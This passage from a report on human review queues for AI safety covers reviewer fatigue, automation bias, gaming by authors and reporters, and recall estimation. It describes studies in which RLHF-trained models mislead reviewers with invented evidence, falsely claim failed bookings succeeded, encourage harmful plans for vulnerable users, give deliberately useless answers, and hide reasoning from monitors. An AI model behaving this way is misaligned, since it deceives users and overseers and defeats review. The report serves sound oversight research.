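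Reviewers' habits can also change over months. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents on GitHub. The reviews came from 400 people, each with at least ten reviews, over 207 days in 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.6% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last.

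Either careless reviewing or better code would produce this pattern, and the study can't separate the two because it had no record of which changes were correct. It does provide evidence against a general rise in leniency, because approvals of code written by people showed no clear trend over the same months. The rise in approvals of agents' code also remained when Yu and colleagues allowed for the calendar date and the size of each change. If better code had come only from new versions of the agents, the date should have explained much of that rise. However, reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks, which would have improved the code as they gained experience. Counting the defects found after approval would be the best way to distinguish careless reviewing from better code.

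Reviewers' written comments would make a poor early warning of careless reviewing. In the GitHub study, four common measures of the comments, including variety of vocabulary and references to specific code, showed no decline. The researchers also trained a small model to tell whether five comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's record, based on how similar they were in meaning to earlier ones. On a scale that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "second half". Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were.

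### When reviewers see the score

If the review tool displays the AI judge's score, reviewers may anchor on it, keeping their own judgement too close to that score. Pesenti and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people reviewed cases that a model had passed to them. Seeing the model's prediction anchored the reviewers' judgement and affected their performance.

Automation bias is a broader tendency to rely too much on automated systems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that use security software, summarises research on people and describes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by flagging a harmless recipe because its score is 0.9. They make an error of omission when they miss something the system didn't flag, such as a dangerous dose with a score of 0.02.

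The effort needed to disagree also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A review tool that lets reviewers accept the judge's verdict with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would therefore encourage them to agree.

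Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of unsafe outputs unaided but defers to the displayed score in one case out of five. The reviewer would then catch only 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, of unsafe outputs with low scores. Displaying scores therefore makes an audit sample much less useful, since most of its outputs have low scores. It would also make the AI judge look better than it is. If reviewers working without the score would agree with the judge 80% of the time, reviewers who defer to it in one case out of five would agree 84% of the time. A classifier trained on their labels would learn partly from the judge's own scores.

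Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore an automated system. Even the good ranking in the example sends reviewers 440 safe outputs out of 500, so some may start to dismiss high scores.

### When the queue grows

Reviewers may also check less for a sensible reason, which is that other outputs are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, present a mathematical model of people who check AI drafts. A reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

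threshold = θ / (κ × K)

K is the loss caused by an error that gets through, and κ measures how quickly checking removes errors. θ is the loss from using the reviewer's time, and it rises as the queue becomes more congested because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

In one example, κ and K are both 2. When risky drafts become more common, they take more time to check or repair, congestion grows, and θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316. The risk threshold for checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so a reviewer would check a draft with a 25% risk before the increase but not after it. Drafts above the threshold also get less time. If time is measured in hours, the best check length for a draft with a 50% risk falls from 46 minutes to 13.

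This is a theoretical model. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that reviewers weigh the downsides correctly. Still, the model shows a problem that a team could easily overlook. When the queue is full, the team can see which outputs a priority rule leaves unread, but if reviewers skim instead, their "safe" labels look the same as labels from a careful reading.

The formula also shows why reviewers should know how severe a suspected harm could be. If the loss K were ten times as large and θ stayed at 1.316, the threshold would be only 3.3%. Naming the suspected harm gives reviewers a reason to keep checking dangerous outputs carefully, although it also tells them which harm the AI judge flagged.

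### Mixing in known unsafe outputs

Airports have a practical way to deal with rare targets. Their software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message that the item was fake as soon as the screener spots it. Many countries require this, mainly for training screeners and monitoring their performance.

Becker and colleagues tested whether known targets also help people find the real ones. Their eye-tracking experiment added 50 known targets to 150 ordinary trials, and detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant rise in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the known targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

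Many other remedies have failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it. Having two people search gave mixed results. In an earlier study of seven remedies, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

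When 67 people searched for two kinds of target and all the known targets were of one kind, they got no better at detecting the other kind. A team that takes its known items from past violations may therefore help reviewers notice familiar harms but not new ones. It should vary the items and include invented examples of harms it fears but hasn't yet found.

The extra reading is manageable. The lowest ratio that Becker and colleagues tested was one known item for every five ordinary outputs. At that ratio, an audit sample of 475 outputs would need 95 known items, which would take almost five hours to read and raise the share of unsafe outputs from 0.42% to about 17%. The team would have to exclude the known items when estimating the base rate, but could use them to measure how many unsafe outputs its reviewers miss. It should also reveal each known item after the reviewer has labelled it,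 so that nobody responds to it as a real emergency.

An easier option is to shuffle the audit sample into the top 500. The combined set would contain about 62 unsafe outputs out of 975, or 6.4%, and reviewers would avoid a long stretch in which only 0.42% of outputs are unsafe. But they would see fewer violations while reading the top of the queue, which could make them miss more there.

### Judging first and taking breaks

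Hiding the AI judge's score prevents reviewers from anchoring on the number, but an output's place in the queue still gives them a hint about the score. The team can mostly fix this by shuffling each batch before reviewers see it. It can show the score once the reviewer has recorded a label, and let the reviewer change the label. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI system's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The team should store both labels so it can use the first to test the judge and the second to decide what to do about the output.

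Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. In a review queue, the team could deliberately give a known unsafe output a low score and see whether reviewers still flag it. New reviewers could practise on real mistakes the AI judge has made, because people's early experience with a system strongly affects how they use it later.

The evidence for breaks and rotation is less direct. If people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, a break or a change of task should help more than an instruction to look harder. One remedy proposed for other kinds of automation is to vary tasks enough to keep people engaged. A team could rotate reviewers between agent logs and short answers, and use known items to check whether they miss more towards the end of a shift. Becker and colleagues suggest using known targets similarly,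 to identify when someone needs a break.

### When hints help

Hiding everything the software has found would also waste reviewers' time. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Beutel, Koes and colleagues, 2022) tested hints for people who reviewed videos at Google. The reviewers had limited time to find violations of many detailed policies in fairly long videos. The hints came from models trained on earlier reviewers' labels, and marked the parts of a video that probably broke a particular policy. They improved reviewers' decisions and helped them mark violations in more detail in about the same time. The new labels then improved the models.

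These results are consistent with the evidence on automation bias. A hint that points to a passage helps the reviewer search, and the reviewer can check the hint by reading the passage. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A marked command in an hour-long agent log meets that condition much better than a bare risk score or a long argument for why the session is safe.

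Hints can still draw attention away from unmarked passages. If reviewers skip those passages, they will miss any problems there, just as the ranking can lead them to miss problems in low-ranked records. A team can use hints for long records in the main queue, but reviewers should read the audit sample without them.

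## How reviewers' approval is gamed

Tired or rushed reviewers make accidental mistakes across many kinds of output, and a second reader usually corrects them. The problem is worse when a model is rewarded for approval, because it then produces more of the kinds of unsafe output that reviewers repeatedly overlook.

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of unsafe answers in plain language but only 40% of those that quote an official-sounding source. If one unsafe answer in ten quotes such a source, reviewers catch about 90% of unsafe answers overall. If training that rewards approval leads eight in ten to quote one, reviewers catch only 51%, even though they are as careful as before. Training can't exploit random mistakes nearly as much, because reviewers will usually catch a similar answer the next time.

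A model can game reviewers' approval without intending to deceive them. Training makes it more likely to repeat whatever they approved, and reinforces an unsafe answer they approved because of a blind spot just as much as a good one.

### Models trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train models on people's approval, made models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people. They used two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, one for reading comprehension and one for programming.

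In the reading task, the model got a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Reviewers didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct decisions.

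The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated a reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The simulated verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two humans.

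| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Reviewers worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, so a few gullible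 people did not cause the result.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, but they had fewer of the faults that reviewers looked for first. One program passed all four of a reviewer's tests but only 27% of the official ones. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward had caused the misleading outputs.

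Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting sabotage that researchers had planted in another model, but this one did little better than guessing. OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation probes, which may work quite differently, but the result is a reason to test such probes on outputs that have misled people as well as on planted misbehaviour.

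The experiment measured correctness, and a wrong answer about a story isn't dangerous. The models were also small even for 2024, and the reward in the programming task came from tests instead of people. A more serious objection is to how the researchers trained the reading model.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off after about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training mostly rewarded persuasion.

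Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests suggests another cause as well. When they kept the newer model but again removed most of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

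Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training software commonly cuts text short, and that withholding the story imitated reviewers who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

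The human results hold despite the critique, because real reviewers did approve more of the wrong answers. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such answers. The conditions are still informative for a safety team because the reward came from a judge that couldn't check the facts, and a reviewer who reads an agent's summary of its work without the log is in much the same position.

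Other studies give mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers with the top rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric and two other kinds of misleading language also became more frequent in a marketplace-based test. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined a different kind of deception, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Models trained on preferences did this about as often as models trained on example answers (p = 0.44). The comparison covered only six checkpoints (saved versions of models), so it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

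### Feedback from users

Users' ratings are easier to game than paid reviewers' labels. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

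The model learned to do this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. It identified those users from clues in their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 10 with such users, and fewer still in which they raised a dangerous subject. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

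Two attempted remedies partly backfired. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about the ticket. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault. In the drug-use setting, the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations the judge let through.

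Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid reviewer who will rate its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many reviewers share. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves as they talk to the model. The researchers designed the simulated user ratings to reward harm in certain situations, so the study shows what training on such ratings can do but not how often real users give them.

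In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

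OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. None of its tests before release had specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement that blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

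OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. The trial was also poorly suited to catching the problem, because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had increased.

### How a persuasive output sinks its neighbours

When reviewers approve a persuasive unsafe output, the classifier learns from their label and rates similar outputs as less risky. Wen and colleagues' figures can illustrate the size of the effect, although they concern wrong answers rather than unsafe ones. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of answer is unsafe and reviewers approve 41.0% of the unsafe ones, the rate at which they approved wrong answers before training in the first setting. Ignoring safe answers flagged by mistake, they label 17.7% of all answers of this kind unsafe.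 If they come to approve 65.1% of the unsafe ones, that share falls to 10.5%.

A classifier trained on the new labels will assign a lower risk to the whole group. If reviewers have time only for outputs with an estimated risk above 15%, they will stop seeing this kind of answer, including the crude cases they would still have caught. They then add no new labels that could raise the estimate again. The team also records fewer violations and may conclude that the model has become safer. An AI judge that is swayed by wording can start the same process before anyone has read an answer.

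### Authors who adapt to a filter

People outside the team can also learn what gets through. On social media, they change hashtags or disguise key terms so that a filter won't recognise a post. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model authors who want to follow a harmful trend but would also like to stay close to what they first meant to say:

author's benefit = gain from following the trend, if the post gets through − c × (change to the post)²

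The constant c measures how hard it is for the author to make changes. In a simple version, a number measures how far a post follows the trend, and the author's gain equals that number. An author who starts at 0.2 with c at 0.5 would move to 1.2 if there were no filter. If the filter removes everything above 0.7, that author's best choice is to stop at 0.7. An author with c at 2 would only move to 0.45, so the filter would not affect them.

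Posts therefore gather just below the filter's threshold. Ahmadi and colleagues see this as an advantage because the filter keeps authors closer to their original message, and they recommend setting the threshold where there is a lot of content. They tested their method only on synthetic data. For a safety team, this means that outputs just below the threshold may include some that their authors toned down only as much as they needed to pass.

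A ranked queue is harder to game than a fixed filter because the lowest score that reviewers reach depends on how many hours they work and which other outputs are in the pool. Outsiders can still learn over time which kinds of output never get a response. A team can watch for an unusual number of scores just below the usual cutoff and read a random sample of those outputs. Audit samples also help because they can include outputs with any score, so an author can't rule out review by keeping a score low.

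### Coordinated reports

User reports also put items in the review queue. Where moderators read reported items first, as some on Reddit do, a group can report harmless material to punish someone or to keep reviewers busy.

Suppose users normally report 100 outputs in a period and 30 of them are unsafe. A coordinated group then reports another 200, all harmless. If the team reads every reported output, the false reports take up 10 of its 25 hours of review time. If 5% of the 200 outputs it would otherwise have read in that time were unsafe, the team misses 10 violations.

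The second effect lasts longer. Reviewers correctly label the 200 outputs the group reported as safe, so the share of reported outputs that are unsafe falls from 30% to 10%. A classifier that uses reports as a feature will then give them less weight, and outputs that are honestly reported will also wait longer for review.

As a defence, the team can weight reports by each account's past accuracy, as it can weight reviewers by their reliability. It can also count a burst of similar reports as one when it sets the priority score. But a burst may be genuine, for example when a dangerous answer spreads quickly, so someone should read one or two of the reported outputs before the team lowers the priority of the others.

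### Careless, automated and false labels

Reviewers may also have reasons to record labels that don't reflect their own judgement. If the team pays them for each output they judge, careless work earns more per hour. While recruiting, Wen and colleagues hired 20 programmers, had each judge 10 programs, and kept only half. They dropped people whose answers looked as if ChatGPT had written them, and people who were very careless, for example by testing a program with input in the wrong format and then declaring the program wrong. In the reading task they kept 35 of 45 people, after removing those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. They didn't report how many people cheated and how many were just careless, and such small groups are weak evidence about professional reviewers.

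Careless labels are hard to notice when violations are rare. In the example pool of 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who marks everything safe without reading it is correct on about 88% of the first 500 outputs and about 99.6% of an audit sample. Testing reviewers on outputs known to be unsafe reveals the problem quickly, because this reviewer will flag none of them, while a good reviewer might flag about 90%.

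A reviewer who copies a chatbot's verdicts may do quite well on known items, because the chatbot recognises familiar harms. But the copying can mislead the team when it combines labels. Suppose 10% of the outputs in a queue are unsafe, and three reviewers each seem to catch 90% of unsafe outputs and pass 95% of safe ones. One flags an answer and the other two pass it. If all three worked independently, the answer would have about a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the two who passed it had copied the same chatbot, their labels would provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance would be about 17%.

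Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming tool so that reviewers couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. A team can also compare reviewers' mistakes with those of common chatbots. If a reviewer repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as a particular chatbot, the team has a reason to ask how that reviewer works.

Deliberately false labels can do more damage than careless ones, because the person giving them can choose which output they favour. Williams and colleagues list malicious ratings as one reason user feedback can't be fully trusted, but they didn't measure the effect of such ratings. A few false labels might be enough to nearly close the gap between two outputs. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, reviewers judged output A worse than output B in 8 of 10 comparisons, which put their scores 1.39 apart. Adding five false comparisons that name B as the worse output would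 make the count 8 to 7 and shrink the gap to 0.13.

Single labels have the same weakness when a topic is rare. Suppose only 40 of a team's 5,000 labels concern one topic, and 10 of those 40 are "unsafe". A reviewer who adds 40 false "safe" labels halves the topic's apparent risk, from 25% to 12.5%. These labels make up less than 1% of the total, so they would barely affect an overall measure of agreement.

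The team could limit any one person to a fifth of the labels on a topic. Only 10 of the 40 false labels would then count, and the apparent risk would be 20%. But the limit would also apply to a pharmacist who is the only reviewer able to recognise a dangerous dose. For topics that depend on one expert, a second qualified person could check a sample of the labels instead. The team should also assign outputs at random among qualified reviewers, because someone who can't choose what to label will find it much harder to concentrate false labels on one topic.

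### Checking approval against other evidence

The most direct defence against persuasive outputs is to have an expert with more time reread them. This is more useful when the outputs are more misleading. For a reviewer who missed 10% of unsafe outputs, rechecking those that passed among the first 500 found about one missed violation per 79 readings. If the reviewer had instead approved 65.1% of the 60 unsafe outputs, 39 of the 457 that passed would be unsafe, and an expert who caught 90% of them would find one per 13 readings.

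A team can find out which case it is in by having an expert carefully re-read 50 randomly chosen outputs that passed review. On average, the sample would contain about four violations in the second case and less than one in the first. Extra time may not be enough, though. Wen and colleagues' programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The expert should spend the time checking sources and results, because an expert who only re-reads a persuasive argument may be persuaded again.

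Checking outcomes avoids the need to judge the model's argument. In the booking example, the user saw only the model's claim that the ticket was booked, while the tool's log recorded an error. A reviewer with the log would see the lie at once, and software could compare the claim with the log for every booking. For many harms, there is no such record, or it comes too late. For example, the team may never learn whether a child received the wrong dose. Models can also game partial checks, as happened with the programs that passed the two easiest tests.

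Another defence is to keep some judgements out of training. Once training rewards the model for satisfying certain reviewers, their approval is weaker evidence of safety. A team that uses reviewers' labels to improve the model as well as the queue can reserve a separate group of reviewers for audits and never use their labels as a reward. It should also avoid repeatedly choosing between versions of a model by their audit results, since that selects for faults the auditors overlook.

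Choosing auditors who didn't provide the training feedback isn't enough. In the reading experiment with the general reward, the preferences came from Chatbot Arena's users and the reviewers from a freelancing website, yet the reviewers approved 70.2% of the wrong answers. Both groups presumably found the same kinds of argument convincing. Auditors therefore need better evidence or more time than the people whose judgements shape the training.

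Expert testers need some influence over release decisions. OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to favourable ratings and released it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such judgements, even when trial results look good.

### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI separates training from review for one part of the record, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines the company published on 29 September 2026 recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders, the programs that score outputs during reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover only training, and the AI judge that monitored OpenAI's coding agents in March 2026 did read their reasoning.

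The rule exists because a grader can change what the model writes without changing what it does. Suppose an agent writes that it will fake a test result, and the grader penalises it. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer faking results, or by faking them without writing about it. In the second case, a reviewer or AI judge who relies on the reasoning sees a session that looks harmless and labels it safe. The classifier then gives similar sessions lower risk scores.

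OpenAI has not always kept to this rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders had access to the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI used as the AI judge for its coding agents. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis.

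The rule also can't guarantee that reasoning is informative. Williams and colleagues trained their models on user ratings without written reasoning, so no grader could have rewarded or penalised it. When they later had a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer who trusted that reasoning would have been less likely to flag the advice.

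A model may also write down less of its reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers saw signs of this in OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, and says the company measures this during training and before deployment.

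A review team can protect itself by scoring each session twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once from its actions and their results alone. If the commands look dangerous but the reasoning makes them sound harmless, the session should move up the queue. This works only if the record of the actions is genuine, which is one reason to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, another of OpenAI's September recommendations.

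## Estimating the unsafe outputs that nobody reviewed

Separate scores and tamper-proof records only help with outputs that somebody reads. In the hypothetical pool, 40 of the 100 unsafe outputs are among the 9,500 that nobody reviewed, and a real team would know only about the 60 it found.

### Labels from the top of the queue only

Statisticians call this problem selective labelling, and retraining can make it worse. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed outputs are dosing errors in Bengali, and the first 500 include only five Bengali outputs, all safe. Retraining on those labels pushes the Bengali scores down further. Testing the classifier on labels held back from training doesn't expose the fault, because they come from the same 500 outputs.

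Precision doesn't measure how many unsafe outputs went unread. If reviewers read the top 500 outputs and find 60 unsafe ones, precision is 12% whether the unread outputs include no unsafe ones or 400, although recall would be 100% in the first case and 13% in the second. Precision can even rise while reviewers see fewer kinds of harm. For example, retraining may fill the top of the queue with a familiar violation, so that reviewers find 70 unsafe outputs instead of 60.

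### What 600 random readings can show

Suppose the team draws an audit sample of 600 from the 9,500 unread outputs and finds 2 unsafe ones, or 0.33% of the sample. Lawyers call this share elusion when they measure it among unread documents. If the same share holds for all 9,500, reviewers missed about 32 unsafe outputs, and recall is 60 / (60 + 32), or about 65%. Even with an elusion of only 0.33%, reviewers would have missed about a third of the unsafe outputs.

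Finding only two unsafe outputs gives very little evidence for estimating how many were missed. The 95% interval for the unsafe share runs from about 0.04% to 1.2%, which means between 4 and 114 missed outputs. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 94%.

| Unsafe outputs found in 600 | Estimated number missed | 95% range | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 to 114 | 34% to 94% |
| 0 | 0 | up to about 48 | at least about 56% |

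The second row uses the "rule of three", a shortcut for samples in which reviewers found no violations. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit, here 3/600, or 0.5% of the unread outputs. There could therefore still be dozens of missed violations even when a sample of 600 contains none.

The audit takes 30 hours at three minutes per output, more than the 25 hours the team spent on the queue. A precise estimate of recall would take far longer. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reading about 38,500 documents. The example pool has only 100 unsafe outputs, so the team would have to read most of it to estimate recall that precisely.

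### Errors in the audit labels

A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs would add about 6 false finds to the 2 real ones. Counting all 8 finds in 600 as real would give an estimate of 127 unsafe outputs missed by the ranking and a recall of only 32%. Someone with more time or expertise should therefore reread every find, which takes only 24 minutes for eight outputs. The finds at the top of the queue need the same check, since false flags there make recall look too high.

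Rereading the outputs that a reviewer marked unsafe doesn't reveal the unsafe ones that the reviewer passed. If reviewers catch only 70% of the unsafe outputs in an audit sample, the team should divide its estimate by 0.7. The estimate of missed outputs then rises from 32 to 45, and estimated recall falls to 57%. The team can measure the catch rate by mixing known unsafe outputs into the sample, as long as they are about as hard to recognise as the unsafe outputs already there.

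### Sampling some outputs more heavily

The team can get more finds from the same 600 readings by sampling more heavily where the scores leave most doubt. It then has to weight each find by its chance of selection:

estimated number missed = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over the unsafe outputs in the sample

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each unsafe output found in a sample by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 1,500 of the unread outputs have middling scores and the other 8,000 have very low ones. If the team reads 300 from each group at random, each unsafe output it finds counts as 5 in the first group and about 27 in the second. If it finds 7 in the first group and none in the second, it estimates that the ranking missed 35 unsafe outputs. Without the weights, applying the rate of 7 in 600 to all 9,500 outputs would give an estimate of 111.

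This can be more or less precise than a plain random sample, depending on how well the scores pick out the missed outputs. If 35 of the 40 missed outputs are in the middling group, the estimate's standard error falls from about 24 outputs to 16. If 35 are in the low group, because the classifier failed to detect a whole kind of harm, the standard error rises to about 30. The estimate is still right on average, provided every output had some chance of selection. If the team reads nothing from the low group, weighting cannot account for the harm there.

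Some review systems sample at random throughout the review. AutoStop, which Bron and colleagues tested against their own method, ranks the whole collection and draws documents at random, with higher-ranked documents more likely to be drawn. It weights the relevant documents it finds to estimate the total, so the documents read for the review also serve as the audit sample. Sampling this way makes the search less efficient. The calculation also needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and memory use grows with the square of the collection's size.

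In S-CAL, a method by Cormack and Grossman, reviewers read a stratified sample in which documents lower in the ranking are less likely to be included. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) describes S-CAL as designed for very large and potentially infinite collections.

### Rules of thumb for stopping

Legal and medical reviewers need to know when they have read enough, so researchers have developed stopping rules. The tests described here used existing labels instead of live reviewers, and the documents included news articles, medical abstracts and emails but no AI outputs.

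The simplest rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 or 200. In the example, even if reviewers read the remaining 9,500 outputs in random order, there would be a 43% chance that the next 200 contained nothing unsafe. Bron and colleagues report that earlier studies found this rule often led to low recall or saved little work.

Another rule stops when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer finds. This is a sensible limit on the reading needed per find, but it has no connection with recall. In a safety queue with a low base rate, it might stop review after the first batch. A third rule stops after 2,399 readings plus 1.2 for each find. The 2,399 comes from the sample size needed to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points and has no special meaning for a ranked queue.

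The knee method identifies the point in a review where relevant documents suddenly become scarcer. It divides the rate of relevant documents found before that point by the rate after it, adding 1 to the later count to avoid dividing by zero. Reviewers stop once they have read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio is at least 156 minus the number of relevant documents found, or at least 6 if they have found 150 or more.

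In the example, the rate before the knee is 60 violations in 500 readings. If reviewers found no more, they would stop after 1,300 readings, when the ratio reached 96. If they found ten more, they would need almost 8,400 readings. The method was designed for a recall of 70% and is poorly suited to a small pool with few violations.

Yang and colleagues tested these rules in 450 simulated reviews of news articles. For a recall target of 90%, the root-mean-square error was 17 percentage points for the knee method and 63 for the single-batch rule. The knee method took 2.4 times as much review effort as stopping at the ideal moment, the lowest ratio of any rule at that target.

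### Estimating recall from the scores

Yang and colleagues also proposed Quant, a rule that needs no random sample. It adds up the risk scores:

estimated recall = sum of scores for outputs already read / sum of scores for all outputs

If the scores of the first 500 outputs add up to 60 and those of the other 9,500 add up to 40, estimated recall is 60%. The estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the classifier's calibration. If the classifier gives low scores to the Bengali dosing errors and the unread scores add up to only 10, the estimate rises to 86% and reviewers stop earlier. Quant therefore undercounts the unsafe outputs that the classifier misses, which are the ones the team is trying to count.

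QuantCI is a more cautious version of Quant that stops the review only when the lower end of a 95% interval reaches the target. The interval allows for chance but assumes the scores are right. In the news tests, Quant typically missed a 90% target by 22 points, and QuantCI by 14. On easy topics, Quant's scores tended to imply too many unread relevant documents, so reviewers stopped too late. On hard topics, the scores tended to imply too few, so reviewers stopped too early.

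### Extrapolating from how fast finds thin out

In a good ranking, unsafe outputs become rarer further down the list. If reviewers found 40 unsafe outputs in the first 250 and 20 in the next 250, a simple extrapolation would halve the number found in each further 250. The unreviewed outputs would then include 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or about 20 unsafe ones.

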